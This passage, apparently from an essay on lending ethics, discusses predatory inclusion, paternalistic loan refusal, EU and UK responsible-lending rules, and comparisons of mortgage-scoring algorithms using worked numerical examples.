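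Only creditworthy applicants have this right, and banks owe them loans at reasonable rates. The state must help everyone else become creditworthy, at least for crucial purposes, which may include housing. Meyer argues that a duty to lend would not take savers' money, because a bank creates a new deposit whenever it makes a loan. That is a fair answer about savers, but failed loans still cause losses, so the right must be limited to creditworthy applicants.

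The condition protects lenders better than borrowers. Meyer defines creditworthiness as the ability and willingness to keep the terms of the loan, but a borrower can keep the terms and still end up worse off. Meyer also sets the highest reasonable interest rate at the point where the borrower's project would stop being viable. Suppose a borrower gains 4,000, before interest, by repaying a loan and loses 5,000 by defaulting. A lender could charge 3,900 in interest and leave the project just viable, but the borrower would then need a 98% chance of repaying to break even in expectation.

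### Predatory inclusion

*Predatory inclusion* means accepting a group that lenders have long refused, but on terms that harm it. In *Race for Profit* (2019), the historian Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor describes how the US government opened federally insured mortgages to Black buyers in cities in the late 1960s. Estate agents and lenders then sold many of these buyers dilapidated houses. The insurance covered the lenders when buyers defaulted, so the lenders had little reason to care whether buyers defaulted.

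A lender can harm borrowers through the way it collects as well as through what it charges. Sorell describes microcredit schemes that charge around 35% interest and make five or six borrowers liable for one another's debts. Members who fall behind come under pressure from the others and can become outcasts. Palmer (2013), in *The Andhra Pradesh Microfinance Crisis and American Payday Lending*, sees parallels between microcredit in India and payday loans, and argues that ethical lending to the poor requires attention to how vulnerable they are.

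Better prediction could reduce this problem or make it worse. Langenbucher (2022), in *Consumer Credit in The Age of AI*, explains that machine learning makes it cheaper to find "invisible prime" applicants, who are safer than their credit scores suggest. But lenders range from those that price these applicants' loans fairly to those that look for ways to exploit them.

An approval rate cannot distinguish the two. Suppose a loan is worth 3,000 to a borrower who repays, before interest, while a default leaves the borrower 6,000 worse off than a refusal and costs the lender 5,000. The lender used to refuse everyone in the protected group and now approves 80% of them at a higher price:

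| | Comparison group | Protected group, before | Protected group, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Interest on each loan | 1,000 | – | 2,500 |
| Approved borrowers who repay | 90% | – | 75% |
| Lender's average profit per loan | 400 | – | 625 |
| Borrower's average gain per loan | 1,200 | – | −1,125 |
| Average utility per applicant | 960 | 0 | −900 |

The gap in approval rates disappears, but the utility difference nearly doubles, from 960 to 1,860. The protected group was better off when the lender refused everyone in the group.

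The returns test that Coots and colleagues used would indicate a problem here, because the lender earns more on the protected group's loans. If competition pushed the interest down to 2,200, the test would no longer indicate one, because the lender would earn 400 per loan in both groups. Protected-group borrowers would still lose an average of 900 each. Predatory inclusion can therefore occur without unusual profits.

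A utility measure detects the harm only if the utilities reflect the terms each borrower gets. Fadina and Schmidt give each outcome the same value in both groups. An auditor who did the same, and valued every repaid loan at the comparison group's 2,000, would calculate that protected-group borrowers break even on average. The utility difference would stay at 960, as if the expensive loans had done no harm. A utility audit therefore needs each borrower's interest rate, fees and collection terms as well as the outcome.

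### Refusing a loan for the borrower's own good

Overriding people's choices for their own good is *paternalistic*. A lender faces this issue when it would profit from a loan that would probably harm a willing borrower. For example, when the lender with good collateral described earlier lent to someone with a 60% chance of repaying, it gained 200 on average and the borrower lost 600.

One reason for the lender to refuse is that it has records of thousands of similar loans, while the applicant may have taken out only a few and may be overconfident. The lender would also be earning money from a transaction it expects to do harm. By refusing, it only declines to take part, and the applicant can still go elsewhere.

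But a refused applicant may turn to a more expensive lender, and the refusal then makes things worse. The lender also knows much more about the risk than about what is at stake for the applicant. The average loss of 600 assumes that a default does twice as much harm as a repaid loan does good. At a 60% chance of repaying, the loan is worth taking for anyone for whom a default would do less than 1.5 times as much harm as repayment would do good. Someone who will lose a job without a car repair could easily be in that position.

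Another objection to refusal is that it protects some applicants at the expense of others. If 100 applicants each have a 60% chance of repaying, refusing them all spares about 40 a loss of 6,000 each and denies about 60 a gain of 3,000 each. The lender can reply that nobody knows in advance who will repay, so each applicant faces the same bad gamble. That reply is reasonable if the applicants also see the loan as a bad gamble, but they applied for it, which suggests they don't.

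The lender could resolve some of these cases by telling applicants that four in ten people like them default and explaining what happens to those who do. If they still want the loan, their choice is better evidence about their interests than the lender's guess, though some people will always believe they are the exception. Refusing outright seems right only when the loan would be bad for the applicant on any plausible view of the stakes. With a 10% chance of repaying, for instance, the loan is worth the risk to the applicant only if repaying it would do them more than nine times as much good as defaulting would do harm.

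A law that forbids such loans needs a stronger justification than one lender's refusal, because it leaves borrowers no legal way to borrow on those terms. But a law also applies to every lender, so a lender that turns down harmful but profitable loans does not lose business to less scrupulous rivals.

### Responsible-lending law

Europe's lawmakers have accepted part of the paternalist case. Article 18 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) requires lenders to make a "thorough assessment" of a consumer's creditworthiness before any credit agreement. They must do so "in the interest of the consumer", to prevent reckless lending and excessive debt. Member states had to adopt national rules by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). Most of the directive does not apply to agreements that already existed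 on the later date. According to a European Parliament summary, the directive also covers loans below €200 and buy-now-pay-later products, which earlier rules left out.

The phrase "in the interest of the consumer" makes the assessment a duty to the borrower as well as a precaution for the lender. But the article doesn't set a utility test, because it directs lenders to consider whether the consumer is likely to meet the loan's obligations, not whether the loan will leave the consumer better off.

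British rules are more specific. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates consumer lending in the United Kingdom. Its *CONC 5.2A Creditworthiness assessment* (2018) separates two risks that lenders often treat as one. *Credit risk* is the risk that the customer will not pay on time. *Affordability risk* is the risk to the customer of being unable to pay without borrowing more, missing other bills or significantly harming their finances. Before lending, a firm must be able to show that it assessed both and had "proper regard" to affordability.

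The lender's risk and the borrower's risk differ when a borrower repays by going without something important. On the example bank's point values, 100 borrowers with a 90% chance of repaying gain an average of 7 points. If 15 of the 90 who repay do so by falling behind on the rent, and end up 10 points worse off instead of 10 better off, the average gain falls to 4. The lender's records would be the same in both cases, and a utility measure that gives every repaid loan the same value would still show an average gain of 7. If such borrowers are more common in the protected group, the measure will understate the group's disadvantage.

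The FCA's treatment of collateral is also well designed. When a lender assesses affordability, it must ignore any guarantee or other security. Collateral protects the lender but doesn't make the payments any easier for the borrower. The rules sensibly exempt pawnbrokers if the customer cannot lose more than the pawned item is worth, since that limits the harm of a default.

According to the lenders' trade body CCTA (2017), the FCA's 2017 proposals contrasted "profitable and affordable" lending with "profitable but unaffordable" lending. The final rules leave firms a good deal of judgment. *Assessing creditworthiness in consumer credit*, a summary by the law firm Walker Morris, reports that the FCA wanted to eliminate foreseeably unaffordable lending but feared that very prescriptive rules would do harm.

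That fear is justified, because an affordability test does not measure what happens to people who are refused. Many of the South African applicants in Karlan and Zinman's trial might have failed the British test, yet on average the loans helped them. The rules make some allowance for loans that should raise the borrower's income. A lender may count the expected rise if it has good evidence, as with a student loan, and should consider postponing repayment if the rise doesn't come.

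### Comparing algorithms with each other

A lender that wants to widen access and avoid harm will often have to trade one against the other. In *Algorithmic Fairness in Mortgage Lending*, Lee and Floridi (2020) argue that lenders should compare the available algorithms with one another on the aims that matter, instead of testing each one against a fixed condition such as equal error rates. These fixed conditions conflict with one another, and the limits that auditors apply to them, such as a gap of less than 10%, are arbitrary. In their data, switching from one algorithm to another narrowed one gap by 30 percentage points and widened another by 15. They find it hard to tell from these numbers whether the switch would be an improvement.

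Lee and Floridi demonstrated their approach on a random sample of US mortgage applications from 2011, with 50,000 that lenders had approved and 50,000 they had refused. All the applicants were Black or non-Hispanic white. Lenders had approved 52% of the white applicants in the sample and 29% of the Black applicants. Lee and Floridi trained five algorithms to predict these decisions without using race or sex, and compared the algorithms in two ways.

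They measured *financial inclusion* by imagining a lender with $1 billion to lend and multiplying that sum by the algorithm's accuracy. They measured the effect on minority borrowers by the share of Black applicants the algorithm would refuse. Two of their comparisons show how the method works:

| Change of algorithm | Financial inclusion | Black applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| From naive Bayes to a random forest | +$55.3 million | −10.7 percentage points |
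| From logistic regression to a decision tree | +$15.6 million | +3.8 percentage points |

The first change improves both measures, so a lender can reject naive Bayes without deciding how much each aim matters, but the second change requires that decision. More accurate algorithms generally refused more Black applicants, with naive Bayes as the main exception.

The lender's choice of algorithm mattered more than whether the algorithm could use race, partly because other facts about applicants already helped predict their race. With the other inputs held at typical values, an applicant for a mortgage insured by the Federal Housing Administration had an estimated 36% chance of being Black, compared with 19% for other applicants.

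The argument for comparing options is stronger than these particular measures. The mortgage records do not show who defaulted, so Lee and Floridi assume that everyone past lenders approved repaid and everyone they refused would have defaulted. An algorithm then counts as accurate if it copies past lenders' decisions, including any prejudiced ones. Accuracy also rises with every correct refusal, even though a refusal gives nobody a loan. The $55.3 million is not extra lending, because the imaginary lender lends its $1 billion in any case.

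The measure of harm to Black applicants has the opposite fault, because it counts every refusal as a harm, even when the applicant, on Lee and Floridi's own assumption, would have defaulted. An algorithm that approved every Black applicant would get a perfect score. Lee and Floridi also assume that everyone borrows on the same terms, although they cite an audit in which lenders more often steered minority borrowers towards federally insured mortgages, which cost substantially more. Their comparison would therefore miss predatory inclusion.

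They describe the exercise as a demonstration and expect others to replace the measures. Each group's expected utility and the lender's profit would be better measures. A lender would still need an absolute standard, because it decides which algorithms to compare, and a harmful algorithm can look good beside a worse one. One such standard is that loans should not leave either group's borrowers worse off, on average, than if they had been refused.

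### Disadvantages the lender did not cause

A lender can meet that standard and still leave a large gap between groups, much of it due to differences in income and wealth. Meyer would make the state responsible for helping people whom banks have good reason to refuse. The state could give all citizens some capital when they reach adulthood, help people find work that lets them save, or teach them about finance. Meyer opposes asking banks to lower their lending standards, because more bad loans would endanger financial stability.

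Public funding would also divide the cost more fairly. If each lender had to offset the disadvantages of its own applicants, lenders that served poor areas would pay the most and those that avoided them would pay nothing, which would give lenders a reason to leave the areas that need them.

Lenders have sometimes contributed to the disadvantage, however. Lee and Floridi review evidence that lenders advertised less in minority neighbourhoods, and that lenders in Chicago quoted Black applicants smaller loans and gave them less help than similar white applicants. This leaves fewer records of good loans to Black borrowers, so models trained on lending records may overestimate the group's risk. A lender has a much weaker claim on taxpayers if its own industry created the problem.

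Lenders also control part of the harm that follows from a disadvantage they did not create. In Fadina and Schmidt's mortgage model, almost half of the utility difference came from forced sales after default, and the rest came from the protected group's lower wealth. The lender has a great deal of influence over how it sells the houses of borrowers who default. It seems reasonable to hold the lender responsible for what its terms add to a disadvantage and the public responsible for the rest.

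The weakness of this division is that the public may never pay its share. Langenbucher lists the cost of equal access among four subjects that lawmakers still need to work on. Until they act, applicants gain little from the argument that somebody else should help them. A lender that can help them at small cost has a good moral reason to do so, but that reason is easier to accept for a bank with large profits than for one that would have to raise its customers' rates.

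### The applicant who is refused anyway

A policy that makes two groups equal on average may do nothing for some of their members. The example bank could close its utility difference of 2.8 points by giving its 40 protected-group borrowers better terms, worth 7 more points to each. Both groups would then average 5.6 points, but the other 60 applicants in the protected group would still get nothing, including the 24 who would have repaid.

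This complaint matters in Meyer's theory because the theory requires institutions to be justifiable to each person, not just beneficial in total. Meyer observes that a bank may refuse ten applicants even if it knows that six of them would repay. If a lender earns 1,000 on a repaid loan and loses 5,000 on a default, it would lose 14,000 by approving all ten. Refusing them is therefore sound business, even though it is a mistake about the six who would repay.

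On Meyer's view, those six can demand a competent assessment, though they cannot demand that the bank lend to all ten. Banks do wrong if they turn people away for lacking a credit history or the standard documents when a closer look would show that those people could repay. The duty falls on banks jointly, so one bank may specialize as long as another serves the people it leaves out. It is harder to say how much a bank must spend on the closer look, and Meyer leaves the details of good credit assessment for other work.

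The demand for individual justification is also a reason against levelling down. If the example bank refused 40 good applicants in the comparison group to equalize the averages, each of those applicants could reasonably reject that policy because it would help nobody.

Fairness to groups matters as well as fairness to individuals. Lee and Floridi point out that treating similar people alike requires a way to measure similarity, and race affects many of the facts lenders would use. Two applicants may look different on paper only because a loan officer steered one of them towards a more expensive mortgage. Refused applicants can rarely discover this from their own cases, but a comparison of groups may reveal it.

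British affordability rules let a lender estimate a customer's essential spending from statistics about other people, unless it knows or has reason to suspect that the customer spends significantly more or that the figures don't fit the customer's situation. A similar rule for credit scores would let a lender use averages but require it to give applicants a chance to show why the average doesn't fit them before refusing them.
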